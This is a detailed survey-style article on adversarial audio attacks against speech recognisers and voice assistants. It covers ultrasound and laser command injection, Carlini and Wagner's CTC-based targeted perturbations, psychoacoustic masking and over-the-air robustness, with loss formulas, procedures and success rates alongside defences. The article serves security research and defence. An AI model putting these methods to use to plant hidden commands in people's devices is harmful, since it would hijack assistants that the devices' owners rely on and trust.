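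The attack's success still depends partly on the recogniser, because the recovered speech is of poor quality. On the same iPhone SE, Siri recognised the command from 30 cm, while Google's voice search did so from only 16 cm. Training a model to resist adversarial examples would not help, since the model is not making an error. A recogniser that copes better with poor recordings might even extend the attacker's range.

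### Filtering, traces and several microphones

The most direct defence is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound or light. Zhang and colleagues cite the iPhone 6 Plus, the one phone that resisted their commands, as evidence that such a microphone is possible. For light, Sugawara and colleagues suggest an opaque barrier inside the microphone or over its opening, which would block a straight beam but let sound travel around it. Neither change can be made to devices already in people's homes. Guenevere Chen, who worked on a later ultrasound attack, said in a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Hey, Siri* that the vulnerability lies in the microphone's design and that the manufacturer would need to address it.

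Progress in blocking these commands appears to have been slow. In *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* (2024), Li, Zeng and colleagues sent ordinary ultrasound commands to four phones, including an iPhone 14 Pro, from 50 cm away. A commercial recogniser transcribed the recordings with an average of 10.8% of characters wrong, not far above the 6.9% for audible speech.

Software on the device can also look for traces of the squaring. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on ten recordings of "Hey Siri", half of them recovered from ultrasound, and it sorted all 14 test recordings correctly. With so few test recordings, the true error rate could still be nearly one in five.

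Roy and colleagues based their detector on the leftover *m*² term, which an attacker cannot easily avoid. Squaring speech puts energy below 50 Hz, where a human voice has almost none, and this energy rises and falls with the command. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois list three traces the detector uses: the power below 50 Hz, a correlation, and a lopsided waveform, which arises because a square is never negative.

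The group assumed that the attacker knows about the detector and tries to erase the traces. They argue that adding sound to hide the traces either damages the command or raises the energy in the low band, which is also suspicious. In tests on recordings from Samsung phones and separate microphone chips, the detector caught 98% of attacks, and 97% of the recordings it flagged were attacks. If half of the test recordings were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3% of genuine commands. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands a day would have about four a week rejected, so the detector may need to be more accurate for everyday use.

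A third approach is to disrupt the ultrasound as it arrives. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) sent commands through solid surfaces, such as a table, and woke six smartphones in more than 89.8% of attempts. Their defence plays an inaudible signal that disrupts ultrasonic commands without affecting ordinary speech, and they report that it blocks more than 98% of attacks.

To defend against commands sent by light, a device can compare the signals from its microphones. Sound from a room reaches all of them, whereas a narrow laser beam reaches only one. None of the products in the 2020 study seemed to make this check, since they all had several microphones but accepted a command received by just one. Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested the idea on a phone in *LaserAdv* (2024). Their detector identified every attack on a single microphone, but its accuracy fell to 65% when they lit two at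 once.

An attacker can light several microphones at once. Sugawara and colleagues covered a whole Google Home with the wide beam of a modified flashlight from about 10 metres away. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Laser-Based Command Injection Attacks on Voice-Controlled Microphone Arrays*, later used several lasers against 29 devices, including an iPhone 15 and the control panel of a Tesla Model Y. Comparing the microphones' signals therefore makes the attack harder but does not stop a well-equipped attacker.

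A device could defend against both kinds of attack by asking the user a simple random question before acting, as long as the attacker cannot hear the device. This would make every command slower.

### Perturbations sent by ultrasound and laser

An inaudible command fails if the owner is talking. When Li and colleagues played ordinary speech at the same time as their ultrasound commands, the share of wrong characters rose from 10.8% to 96%. So instead of a command, they sent a perturbation that combines with the owner's speech inside the microphone and makes the recogniser return the attacker's sentence.

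This attack again relies on a real recognition error, so a more robust model could help, as could a microphone that ignores ultrasound. A perturbation sent as ordinary sound has to be quiet or hidden behind other sounds, but one sent by ultrasound can be louder and last longer. Li and colleagues made one universal perturbation that blanked the transcripts of 27,531 recordings not used to create it, and another that changed the transcripts of 18,956 to the attacker's sentence. They report a range of up to 10 metres. The attacker needs the recogniser's parameters and access to the same model of recording device as the victim's, to work out how it distorts ultrasound.

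*LaserAdv* sends the perturbation by laser and needs less knowledge of the victim's system. Zhang, Ma and colleagues developed the attack on DeepSpeech, an open recogniser whose parameters they knew, then transferred it to Whisper and to a recogniser from the Chinese company iFlytek. In physical tests with 20 spoken commands, the attack produced the exact target sentence about 92% of the time on Whisper and 88% on iFlytek.

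The researchers tested the attack on six phones: a Samsung Galaxy S9, an Honor 20 Pro, a Redmi K30 Ultra, an Oppo Reno 9, and two Huawei models, the Enjoy 20 Pro and the Mate 60 Pro. Success rates ranged from just over 72% to 100%, but the only target was the word "Hi". The phones appear to have served as microphones for the three recognisers, so the results do not show that the phones' own assistants would carry out a command.

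The reported range of 120 metres comes from a microphone without a phone's casing or dust mesh. The attack succeeded in only 15% of attempts at that distance, compared with 80% at 80 metres. On the Honor phone, it worked 80% of the time at one metre and 11% at five. A laser perturbation therefore has roughly the same practical limit on phones as the plain laser commands of 2020.

Ultrasound may be easier to use than light, because it no longer requires special loudspeakers. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary loudspeakers to deliver long spoken prompts near the upper limit of hearing to assistants built on large language models.

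## Making any recording transcribe as any sentence

A command sent by ultrasound or laser puts the attacker's words into the recording. Another kind of attack adds a perturbation to a recording of an ordinary sentence, so faint that a listener still hears that sentence while the recogniser returns a different one. Researchers had been attacking image classifiers in a similar way since 2013, but speech turned out to be harder.

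### What Houdini could and could not do

In *Houdini*, Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017) tried to raise the word error rate of an end-to-end recogniser, modelled on Baidu's DeepSpeech 2, as far as possible. Gradient descent cannot do this directly, because a tiny change to the sound usually alters no words and so leaves the error rate unchanged, with no slope to follow.

Houdini replaces the error rate with a measure that has a slope. It multiplies the error rate of the current transcript by a probability that depends on how the network scores that transcript against the correct text. This probability changes smoothly with the sound, so an attacker can calculate which way to change each part of the input.

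The method worked well when the attacker didn't need a specific wrong transcription. On 2,620 audiobook recordings, at the smallest perturbation size tested, it caused a word error rate 2.3 times as high as an attack using the network's ordinary training loss. In a listening test, about 100 people heard an original and an altered clip, then had to say which of them a third clip matched. They were right 53.73% of the time, barely better than guessing.

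Some of these errors carried over to a system the group knew nothing about. They played clips aloud to an Android phone running Google Voice. The phone transcribed one clip, about a man who can "recite a poem", as "I can rest I'm just not sure that you heard". The paper gives only a few such examples and no success rate.

Targeted attacks mostly failed. The researchers tried to turn "a great saint saint Francis Xavier" into "a green thank saint frenzier" and got "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". That is close to the target, but the target already sounded much like the original. When they chose a target that sounded different, the network made mistakes but didn't produce the target, so the attack would be of little use to someone who wants to make a phone open a web page.

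### Using the training loss against the recogniser

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, removed the restriction to similar-sounding phrases. They attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech and counted an attempt as a success only if the transcript matched the target exactly. They used a white-box attack and gave the network the altered sound as a file. Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech* has been a read-only archive since 19 June 2025.

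DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames a second. For each frame, it outputs a probability for every letter, a space and a blank. Like other recognisers built on connectionist temporal classification (CTC), it merges repeats before deleting blanks, so the six-frame path "a a b – – b", where "–" is a blank, first becomes "a b – b" and then "abb". The blanks keep the two *b*s from merging, whereas the path "a a b b b b" would give only "ab".

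Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, calculates that a 50-letter text with no repeated letters has about 10⁴⁰ paths through 100 frames, which is two seconds of sound for DeepSpeech. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these paths, which are too many to add one by one. But two paths that have produced the same part of the text by the same frame can continue in the same ways, so a program can merge them and add their probabilities, which makes the sum quick to compute.

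The CTC loss for a text *y* and a recording *x* is

ℓ(*x*, *y*) = −log P(*y* | *x*)

The loss falls as the target text becomes more probable, and would reach zero if the network were certain of it. The text's probability is calculated using only sums and products of the per-frame probabilities, so the loss has a slope with respect to each of them. The per-frame probabilities depend on the features, which depend on the samples. By working backwards through these steps, a program can calculate how raising or lowering any one of the 16,000 samples in a second of sound would change the loss. The feature calculation had been an obstacle for Carlini in the hidden-command work of 2016. This time the attack calculated slopes through the features and the network together, and adjusted the whole recording at once instead of frame by frame.

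Developers use the same calculation in training. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* (2018) describes the attack as training in reverse, because training changes the model to make the right text more probable, while the attack keeps the model fixed and changes the recording to make a chosen wrong text more probable. So if developers can train a recogniser by gradient descent, an attacker who has its parameters can also use gradient descent to search for such a recording.

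### Lowering the cap

The attacker wants the quietest perturbation *δ* that makes the network transcribe *x* + *δ* as the target *y*. Gradient descent cannot work with that condition as it stands, because a transcript either matches or doesn't. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty:

minimise ‖*δ*‖² + *c* · ℓ(*x* + *δ*, *y*), while dB(*δ*) − dB(*x*) ≤ *τ*

The first term is the sum of the squared samples of the perturbation, which keeps it small. The second is the CTC loss for the target. The constant *c* sets the weight given to reaching the target relative to keeping the perturbation quiet. In the same researchers' earlier attack on image classifiers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), small values of *c* rarely fooled the network, while large ones always did but changed the image more than necessary. The best choice was usually the smallest value for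 which the attack succeeded.

The cap *τ* limits the loudest sample of the perturbation, measured in decibels relative to the loudest sample of the recording. Minimising this peak directly tends to make the search swing back and forth around a solution without settling. Carlini and Wagner therefore lowered it in stages:

1. They set *τ* high enough for the attack to succeed easily.
2. They ran gradient descent until DeepSpeech returned the exact target.
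3. They lowered *τ* and continued from the perturbation they had.
4. They stopped when the search could no longer find a solution, and kept the last one that worked.

A search took up to 5,000 steps, or about an hour on one graphics card. The card could handle ten recordings at once, which cut the average time to a few minutes per recording.

Carlini and Wagner took the first 100 recordings in the Common Voice test set and randomly chose ten wrong sentences as targets for each. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. The perturbation averaged −31 dB relative to the speech, which means its peak amplitude was about one thirty-fifth that of the speech (10^(−31/20) ≈ 0.028). They compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking.

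The paper also describes the altered recordings as more than 99.9% similar to the originals. This probably refers to power, because the difference in amplitude is nearly 3% (0.028), and squaring that gives about 0.0008, or 0.08%.

The loudness of the perturbations varied widely between recordings, with 95% between −15 and −45 dB. Each extra letter in the target sentence required a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder. Longer original recordings made the attack easier, which seemed to roughly offset the effect of longer targets, though the data were too noisy to be sure.

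It is less clear whether people would notice the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner call it nearly inaudible but, unlike Cisse and colleagues, they did not run a listening test. Their web page for *Audio Adversarial Examples* has a clip of "without the dataset the article is useless" and a version that DeepSpeech transcribes as "okay google browse to evil dot com". They describe the difference as subtle and invite visitors to listen closely for it. Qin, Carlini and colleagues later wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that people could easily identify the perturbations in previous targeted attacks.

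### Leaving correct letters alone

Minimizing the CTC loss wastes part of an attacker's perturbation. Suppose the target is "ABCD" and the network already returns "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but making the "A" even clearer also lowers the loss, so gradient descent uses part of the perturbation for that.

Carlini and Wagner's solution was a loss that reaches zero as soon as a letter is right. Let *p* be the network's outputs for one frame, and let *k* be the symbol the attacker wants there. Then the loss for the frame is

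ℓ(*p*, *k*) = max( max_{j≠k} *p*_j − *p*_k , 0 )

If the attacker wants "D" and the network gives "X" 0.5 and "D" 0.3, the loss is 0.2. Once "D" scores higher than every other symbol, the loss is zero, and raising its score further doesn't reduce the loss. The paper prints the two terms inside the outer brackets in the opposite order, which would penalise letters that are right and ignore those that are wrong. This must be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's explanation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* gives the equivalent formula for images with the terms in the order used here.

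To use this loss, the attacker has to decide which symbol should appear in which frame. Trying every path would take far too long, so Carlini and Wagner first ran the attack with the CTC loss and fixed the path that the successful example produced. Starting from that example, they then made the perturbation quieter. They also gave each frame its own constant *c*, because a single constant large enough for the hardest letter to produce would be too large for the rest.

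Changing the loss function reduced the average perturbation from −31 to −38 dB, less than half the original amplitude. With images, the choice of loss had changed the size of the perturbation by a factor of three.

The quieter examples have a drawback that comes from how the recogniser chooses its text. The simplest method, greedy decoding, takes the most probable symbol in every frame and reads the text off that path. This can miss the most probable text. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the network gives the letter *a* 40% and the blank 60%. The most probable single path is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so greedy decoding returns nothing. But the paths "a a", "a –" and "– a" all read as "a", and together they have a probability of 0.64. Beam search deals with this by following many candidate texts at once and adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead to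 each.

Giving one path the highest probability in every frame guarantees the target sentence only under greedy decoding. When Carlini and Wagner decoded the −38 dB examples with beam search, the transcripts were often closer to the target than to the original sentence, but they did not match the target exactly. For a recogniser that uses beam search, the relevant figure is −31 dB.

### Dense text, music and silence

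DeepSpeech can output at most one character per frame, or 50 characters a second. English spoken at 150 words a minute has about 15 characters a second, counting spaces. Carlini and Wagner filled every frame with a character, so a clip can produce far more text than anyone could say in the same time. In a talk about the attack, they used a clip that DeepSpeech normally transcribed as "most of them were staring quietly at the big table". It transcribed the altered version as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, from "the best of times" to "the epoch of incredulity".

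At the full 50 letters a second, the perturbation averaged −18 dB. This puts its peak at about an eighth of the recording's, so it would be much easier to hear. Only one path is possible at this rate, because no frame is left over for a blank or a repeat, so the attack can use the frame-by-frame loss from the start.

The attack also worked on recordings without any speech. Carlini and Wagner took five-second clips of classical music and made DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences from Common Voice. This took 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, and the perturbations averaged −20 dB. One of their published examples is four seconds of a Bach cello suite, which DeepSpeech transcribes as "speech can be embedded in music".

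Silence was the easiest target. A perturbation below −45 dB could make the network return an empty transcription for any sentence, provided the attack accepted either a blank or a space in every frame. The printed formula for this case has the same reversed sign. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings are easier to attack. A long recording contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep those that already resemble the target. With a short recording, the attacker has to create letters that have no corresponding sound in the original.

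Hiding speech from a transcription program could also protect people. The Gradient suggests a device that plays a soft background noise so that a surveillance system finds no speech in a recorded conversation. The 2018 attack could not do this because the attacker had to compute a new perturbation for each recording, which took far longer than the recording lasted.

### Why one gradient step is not enough

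With images, an attacker often needs only one step. The fast gradient sign method computes the slope of the loss for every pixel and moves them all by the same small amount *ε* in the direction that lowers it:

*x*′ = *x* − *ε* · sign(∇ℓ(*x*, *y*))

This works if the network is almost linear near the original image. The slope at the starting point then stays approximately right further away, and thousands of tiny changes add up to a large change in the output.

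Carlini and Wagner tried the same step on audio samples, but it did not produce targeted examples. They plotted the CTC loss in the direction of the single step and towards an adversarial example they had already found. The loss at first fell faster in the direction of the single step, because that direction follows the steepest slope, but it soon levelled off and stayed too high to produce the target. Towards the known example, the loss fell more slowly at first but kept falling until it was below 10, the point at which the network returned the target.

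Their explanation is that the calculation is too non-linear. Computing the MFCC features involves logarithms and other non-linear steps, and DeepSpeech's network is recurrent, meaning that it passes its internal state from each frame to the next, so the non-linearity builds up over the recording. The slope at the starting point is therefore a poor guide to the slope further on, and an attacker has to recalculate it after every small change to the recording.

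A single step could still cause some error, which was also what Houdini did best. Causing an error only requires changing some letters, whereas a targeted attack has to get every letter right. Carlini and Wagner call this preliminary evidence that adversarial audio differs from adversarial images, but in their talk they said that most results on images hold for audio with little modification.

### Why slight noise destroys the effect

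The search for a quiet perturbation lowers the cap until the adversarial example only just works. At that point the target sentence scores barely higher than other transcriptions, and it keeps that lead only because thousands of audio samples have particular values. Ordinary speech has a larger lead, so its words are still the best match after a moderate change, which is why people can use recognisers in a room with a fan running.

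Rounding alone can break an adversarial example. Gradient descent produces fractional sample values, but an audio file stores whole numbers, so saving the file shifts each sample by up to half a unit. Carlini and Wagner said in their talk that they had to add random noise during generation for the examples to survive rounding.

They also found that random noise too weak to change the transcript of a normal recording removed the target sentence from the transcript of an adversarial one. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System*, measured this on DeepSpeech. DeepSpeech transcribed one of their altered recordings as "this is an adversarial example". With slight noise added, it transcribed the same recording as "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer", a garbled version of what the speaker had said.

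Dong and colleagues added noise of different strengths to recordings from three collections and compared the transcripts before and after.

| Noise level | Similarity, normal recordings | Similarity, adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97–100% | 79–96% |
| 50 | 89–98% | 0–12% |
| 100 | 80–97% | 0% |

At level 10, most of the attacker's text remained. At level 50, almost none did, while normal recordings lost between 2% and 11%. The researchers explain that all parts of a perturbation work towards one target, while noise has no direction. Noise of about the same strength as the perturbation breaks up its pattern.

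These figures apply to examples that were not designed to withstand noise, but Carlini and Wagner showed that an attacker can design for it. They minimised the average loss over many random versions of the noise, rather than the loss for one exact waveform, so that most noisy versions would transcribe as the target sentence. The resulting example still worked with noise at −30 dB, but its perturbation was about 10 dB louder, or roughly three times the amplitude, than that of an example made without allowing for noise.

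MP3 compression is harder to prepare for, because it rounds values off, which leaves the attacker no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner got around this by compressing the recording on every step but calculating the slope as though compression had changed nothing. Each step was slightly wrong, but the errors averaged out over many steps. To survive MP3 compression, the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder, or between five and six times the amplitude. That would raise the average perturbation from −31 dB to around −16 dB, about as loud as the worst cases in the main test.

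### What the attack left open

None of the examples worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that this made the attack a limited threat in practice, but expected others to solve the problem. In October 2018, *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* reported examples that succeeded at least half the time through a loudspeaker. Such attacks are still difficult. Protopopov's *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) extended the CTC attack to a newer recogniser, but produced the exact target in at most four of ten plays, and listeners still heard the perturbation as noise.

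Carlini and Wagner also asked which of the defences proposed for image classifiers would help a speech recogniser, since nobody seemed to have tried any on audio. They asked whether universal perturbations exist for audio, as they do for images. The ultrasound attack of 2024 has since used such perturbations.

They left open whether one perturbation could produce the same target on several recognisers. The Google Voice clips in *Houdini* had shown that errors could transfer, but not that chosen sentences could. Transfer appears to depend heavily on how the recognisers work. According to *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), perturbations made on one CTC recogniser transfer to others of the same family, but four such attacks left Whisper's word error rate within about 1.5 percentage points of its rate on clean speech.

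## Hiding the perturbation from the ear and keeping it alive in a room

People could hear the perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, and the attack failed when the recording was played through a loudspeaker. Within a year, researchers had largely solved the first problem by using the speech itself to mask the perturbation. Making the attack work in a real room was harder, partly because a perturbation that survives playback usually has to be louder.

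### How one sound hides another

A loud sound can mask a quieter one near it in pitch or time. Attacks mostly use masking in pitch, according to the 2021 overview *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Deep Neural Network-Based Voice Processing Systems*. MP3 compression calculates which parts of a recording are masked and discards parts that nobody would hear. An attacker can use the same calculation to find where added sound would be masked.

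Qin and colleagues compute the masking threshold for one short window of the recording at a time. In each window, their program looks for maskers, which are peaks that a person could hear in silence and that are the loudest sound within half a Bark. The Bark scale divides most of the hearing range into 24 bands, each one Bark wide. A frequency of *f* hertz lies at

*b*(*f*) = 13 arctan(0.76*f*/1000) + 3.5 arctan((*f*/7500)²)

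A masker at *b* Bark with a level of *L* decibels hides any tone quieter than

*T* = *L* − 6.025 − 0.275*b* − *s*·*d*

where *d* is the distance between the two tones in Bark and *s* is how fast the masking fades. For tones lower than the masker, *s* is 27 dB per Bark. For higher tones it is 27 − 0.37(*L* − 40) if the masker is louder than 40 dB, so loud sounds mask a wider range above them.

Take a masker of 1,000 Hz at 80 dB and a quieter tone at 1,200 Hz. The masker lies at 8.51 Bark and its neighbour 1.19 Bark higher. The masking fades by 27 − 0.37 × 40 = 12.2 dB per Bark, which gives

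*T* = 80 − 6.0 − 2.3 − 12.2 × 1.19 ≈ 57 dB

In silence, a person could hear the 1,200 Hz tone at about 3 dB. With the masker playing, the tone stays inaudible up to about 57 dB, so it would be hidden at 50 dB. A 50 dB tone at 800 Hz would be audible, because the threshold there is only about 35 dB.

For each window, the program adds up the effects of all the maskers and the threshold in silence. This gives the attacker a separate limit for each frequency at each moment.

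These limits depend on the playback volume, which the attacker may not control. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component of the recording to 96 dB in their calculation. If somebody turned the volume down by 30 dB, the masker in the example would fall to 50 dB and the hidden tone next to it to 20 dB. By the same formula, the threshold would fall by more than that, to about 14 dB, so the hidden tone could become audible through headphones in a quiet room.

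### A limit for every frequency

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues applied masking to an attack on the hybrid recogniser Kaldi in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018). They knew Kaldi's parameters and gave it the altered recordings as files.

The attack uses gradient descent but adjusts how much each frequency can change. If *H*(*t*, *k*) is the masking threshold for frequency *k* at time *t*, and *D*(*t*, *k*) is the level of the change so far, the remaining room is

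Φ\*(*t*, *k*) = *H*(*t*, *k*) − *D*(*t*, *k*) + λ

The program sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient by the result, so a frequency with no room left stops changing. A second factor favours frequencies with high thresholds. The tolerance λ lets the change exceed the threshold by a chosen number of decibels.

Before the search, the program also times each sound of the target sentence to fit the original recording as well as possible. With a tolerance of 20 dB, this reduced the word error rate against the target from 64.29% to 36.43%.

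The researchers tested different tolerances on 72 speech recordings, with 500 steps of gradient descent for each.

| Tolerance λ | Word error rate against the target | Average excess over the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | 2.14% | 10.11 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |
| 10 dB | 92.69% | 4.70 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB |

Quieter perturbations were much less reliable. Even with no tolerance, some of the perturbation still exceeded the thresholds, because altering one frequency also affects its neighbours.

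The success rate of up to 98% in the paper's abstract comes from a separate test with up to 5,000 steps, in which 98 of 100 attempts on speech produced the exact target with a tolerance of 40 dB. With music and no tolerance, 91 of 100 succeeded. The targets were also fairly short for the length of the recordings, with at most six speech sounds per second.

Schönherr and colleagues ran two listening tests in a soundproofed chamber, using headphones. In the first, 22 people transcribed original and altered recordings. Their word error rates were almost identical, at 12.59% and 12.61%, and nobody wrote down the hidden sentence. The perturbation did not make the speech harder to understand, but listeners could still have heard it as background noise.

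The second test measured sound quality. Listeners compared several altered versions of a recording with the original and rated each from 0 to 100. The researchers excluded three people who failed the built-in checks, which left 27. Masking clearly improved the ratings, but listeners still usually rated the original higher. The main exception was a recording of birds twittering, for which many people gave the altered versions more than 80 points.

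Later researchers have used masking for other purposes. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (2025) attacks software that cleans up noisy speech, using a similar tolerance. *Dompteur* (2021) uses masking as a defence.

### Full sentences and a stricter listening test

Qin and colleagues attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser with an encoder and a decoder. They included the masking threshold in the loss itself:

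ℓ(*x*, *δ*, *y*) = ℓ_net(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) + *α* · ℓ_θ(*x*, *δ*)

The first term is small when Lingvo transcribes the altered recording *x* + *δ* as the target *y*. The second measures how far the perturbation exceeds the masking threshold. For a window of *N* samples it is

ℓ_θ(*x*, *δ*) = 1/(⌊*N*/2⌋ + 1) · Σ_k max(*p*_δ(*k*) − *θ*_x(*k*), 0)

where *p*_δ(*k*) is the perturbation's level at frequency *k* and *θ*_x(*k*) is the threshold there. In the earlier example, a 60 dB tone at 1,200 Hz would add about 3 to the sum and a 50 dB tone would add nothing. The attacker gains nothing by making an inaudible part of the perturbation even quieter.

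Minimising both terms from the start proved difficult, because a large perturbation is hard to push below the threshold while it also has to fool the network. Qin and colleagues therefore split the search into two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps they set *α* to zero and looked only for the target sentence. They capped the perturbation's amplitude and lowered the cap whenever a check found that the attack had succeeded, much as Carlini and Wagner had done.
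2. For another 4,000 steps they removed the cap and brought in the masking term, with *α* starting at 0.05. Every 20 steps, they raised *α* by a fifth if Lingvo still returned the target. Every 50 steps, they lowered it by a fifth if Lingvo did not.

The second stage can make the perturbation stronger where the speech hides it. Each of the 1,000 attempts used a different full sentence as the target and a recording of about the same length, and all of them succeeded. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the original recordings without any mistake. It was more accurate on the attackers' sentences because the search had adjusted every recording until the transcript matched the target.

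To test whether people could hear the perturbation, the researchers recruited 80 people online and asked them to wear headphones. Each person answered 20 questions of one type and could replay the clips. The researchers excluded three people who got obvious control questions wrong.

| Question and answer counted | Comparison figure | Carlini and Wagner's examples | Masked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
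| Does this clip contain any noise? "Yes" | 19% for originals | 66% | 23% |
| Which clip sounds more natural? Chose the original over the altered clip | 50% by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? "Yes" | 85% for the same clip twice | 24% | 76% |

The first question is closest to a real attack, where the victim hears one recording and has no original to compare it with. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant. But if the 80 people were divided evenly, only about 27 took each test, so the study could have missed a small difference.

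Masking made the perturbation hard to notice, but answers to the other two questions show that some listeners could still hear it. If listeners guessed whenever they heard no difference, a score of 66% would mean they recognised the original in about a third of the pairs.

### Preparing for a room nobody has measured

If somebody claps once in a room, a microphone on the other side records the clap followed by a series of echoes. A recording of a very short sound like this is roughly the room impulse response. Every sample of a longer sound produces the same series of echoes, so the microphone receives

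*x*_h(*n*) = Σ_m *x*(*m*) · *h*(*n* − *m*)

where *x* is the sound played and *h* is the impulse response. Suppose a room had just one echo, half as strong as the direct sound and arriving 10 milliseconds later. At 16,000 samples a second, each recorded sample would be *x*(*n*) + 0.5*x*(*n* − 160). This is enough to change the waveform everywhere, and real rooms have many more echoes, which change when somebody moves the loudspeaker.

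The equipment also distorts the perturbation. In *Metamorph*, Chen, Shangguan and colleagues (2020) played Carlini and Wagner's examples half a metre from several phones in an echo-free chamber. Every transcript still contained wrong characters, because microphones pick up some frequencies more strongly than others. The attack never worked at eight metres in an office. Reduced volume was not the cause, since the recogniser adjusts for loudness.

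An attacker who could measure the victim's room could correct for all this, but would usually need access to the victim's device. The alternative is to find a perturbation that works in many different rooms. With *t* standing for the effect of a randomly chosen room, the attacker minimises the average loss:

minimise E_t[ℓ_net(*f*(*t*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*)], while ‖*δ*‖ < *ε*

This method is called expectation over transformation. It comes from work on images, where researchers used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier took for a rifle from almost every angle. For audio, the program typically picks a random room at each step, adds that room's echoes to the recording, and adjusts the perturbation to work better with them. Over thousands of steps, this favours changes that help in most rooms over those that help in only one.

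Qin and colleagues used 1,000 simulated rooms to create their perturbations and another 100 to test them. Their masked examples from the earlier experiment never worked in the test rooms. Unmasked examples optimised for many rooms produced the exact target 63% to 65% of the time, depending on how loud the perturbation could be.

Qin and colleagues then tried to combine the two methods. About a fifth of the examples stopped working reliably when they added masking. The rest produced the target about half the time, but in a new listening test, 83% of listeners reported noise in these clips, compared with 6% for the originals. They acknowledge that these examples did not fully work through a real loudspeaker.

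### Through real loudspeakers

Yakura and Sakuma, in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, played adversarial examples to DeepSpeech in a meeting room in 2018. They confined the perturbation to between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz, a range that loudspeakers and microphones reproduce fairly well. They optimised it over 615 recorded impulse responses and added random noise during the search.

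The researchers hid three short phrases ("hello world", "open the door" and "ok google") in a Bach cello suite and a pop song. For each of the six combinations, they found an example that worked in all ten plays from a loudspeaker about half a metre from the microphone. These examples also worked every time over FM radio.

The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it appears. For each combination, the researchers played 500 intermediate versions ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that never failed. A version that succeeds in ten plays could easily fail in some of the next hundred, especially when it was chosen from so many candidates.

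The perturbations were also loud. Their signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 13.4 dB down to 0.2 dB, at which the perturbation is almost as strong as the music. Preparing for many rooms did help, though, because without the impulse responses the perturbation had to be louder than the music to work.

Yakura and Sakuma asked 25 people online about each clip. Between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, and one listener compared the sound to "a bad Skype connection or phone call". Nobody recognised the hidden phrase unprompted. When the researchers offered eight possible phrases, only six of the 150 answers were correct, and most people said they were not sure.

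*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) attacked Kaldi without measuring the victim's room. The program simulated rooms between 2 and 15 metres long and wide, and switched to a new one every ten optimization steps. The researchers then played each example five times in a real laboratory, with the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone.

At best, 5 of 20 examples produced the exact target, apparently in at least one of the five plays. With masking, the best result was 2 of 20. Fewer examples worked in rooms with longer echoes, unless the simulation included more of the echo. In a lecture room, a meeting room and an office, one or two of 20 examples worked at roughly two to four metres with a clear path to the microphone. One also worked with the loudspeaker outside the office and the door open.

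*Imperio* reports that its general attack clearly outperformed one tailored to the laboratory. The general attack had lower word error rates, but each version produced six working examples out of 60 across speech, music and birdsong, so knowing the room made no difference to the number of complete successes.

They argue that an attacker needs only one working example and can make many and choose the best. This is reasonable if the attacker can first test them on a copy of the recogniser in a similar room. An attacker who can't test them would probably fail.

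Chen and colleagues got much better results with *Metamorph*. They started with 370 recorded impulse responses, but the first version of their attack worked only within about a metre because the perturbation was too specialised to the rooms and devices in the recordings. So they trained a second network to predict which setting each altered recording came from, and adjusted the perturbation to make those predictions wrong. This removed features that were useful only in particular settings.

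The improved attack succeeded in more than 90% of plays at up to six metres, and in about 85.5% of plays in most positions without a clear path. A version with better sound quality reached three metres. These rates are not directly comparable with those in *Imperio*, because Chen and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech, used a high-quality loudspeaker and counted individual plays. They also assumed that the attacker could play the recording at least 25 dB louder than the background noise. In their example, it plays at 76 dB during a conversation at 40 to 50 dB, so the recording would be hard for anyone in the room to ignore.

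### What "imperceptible" has meant

Chen and colleagues call their audio imperceptible, but they asked 50 volunteers whether any words had changed, not whether they heard anything unusual. The volunteers noticed no change in up to 99.5% of cases. The sound-quality version of the attack makes the perturbation resemble music, birdsong or another familiar background sound, so the researchers expected people to hear it but not find it unusual. That may be enough for an attack, but it doesn't make the perturbation inaudible.

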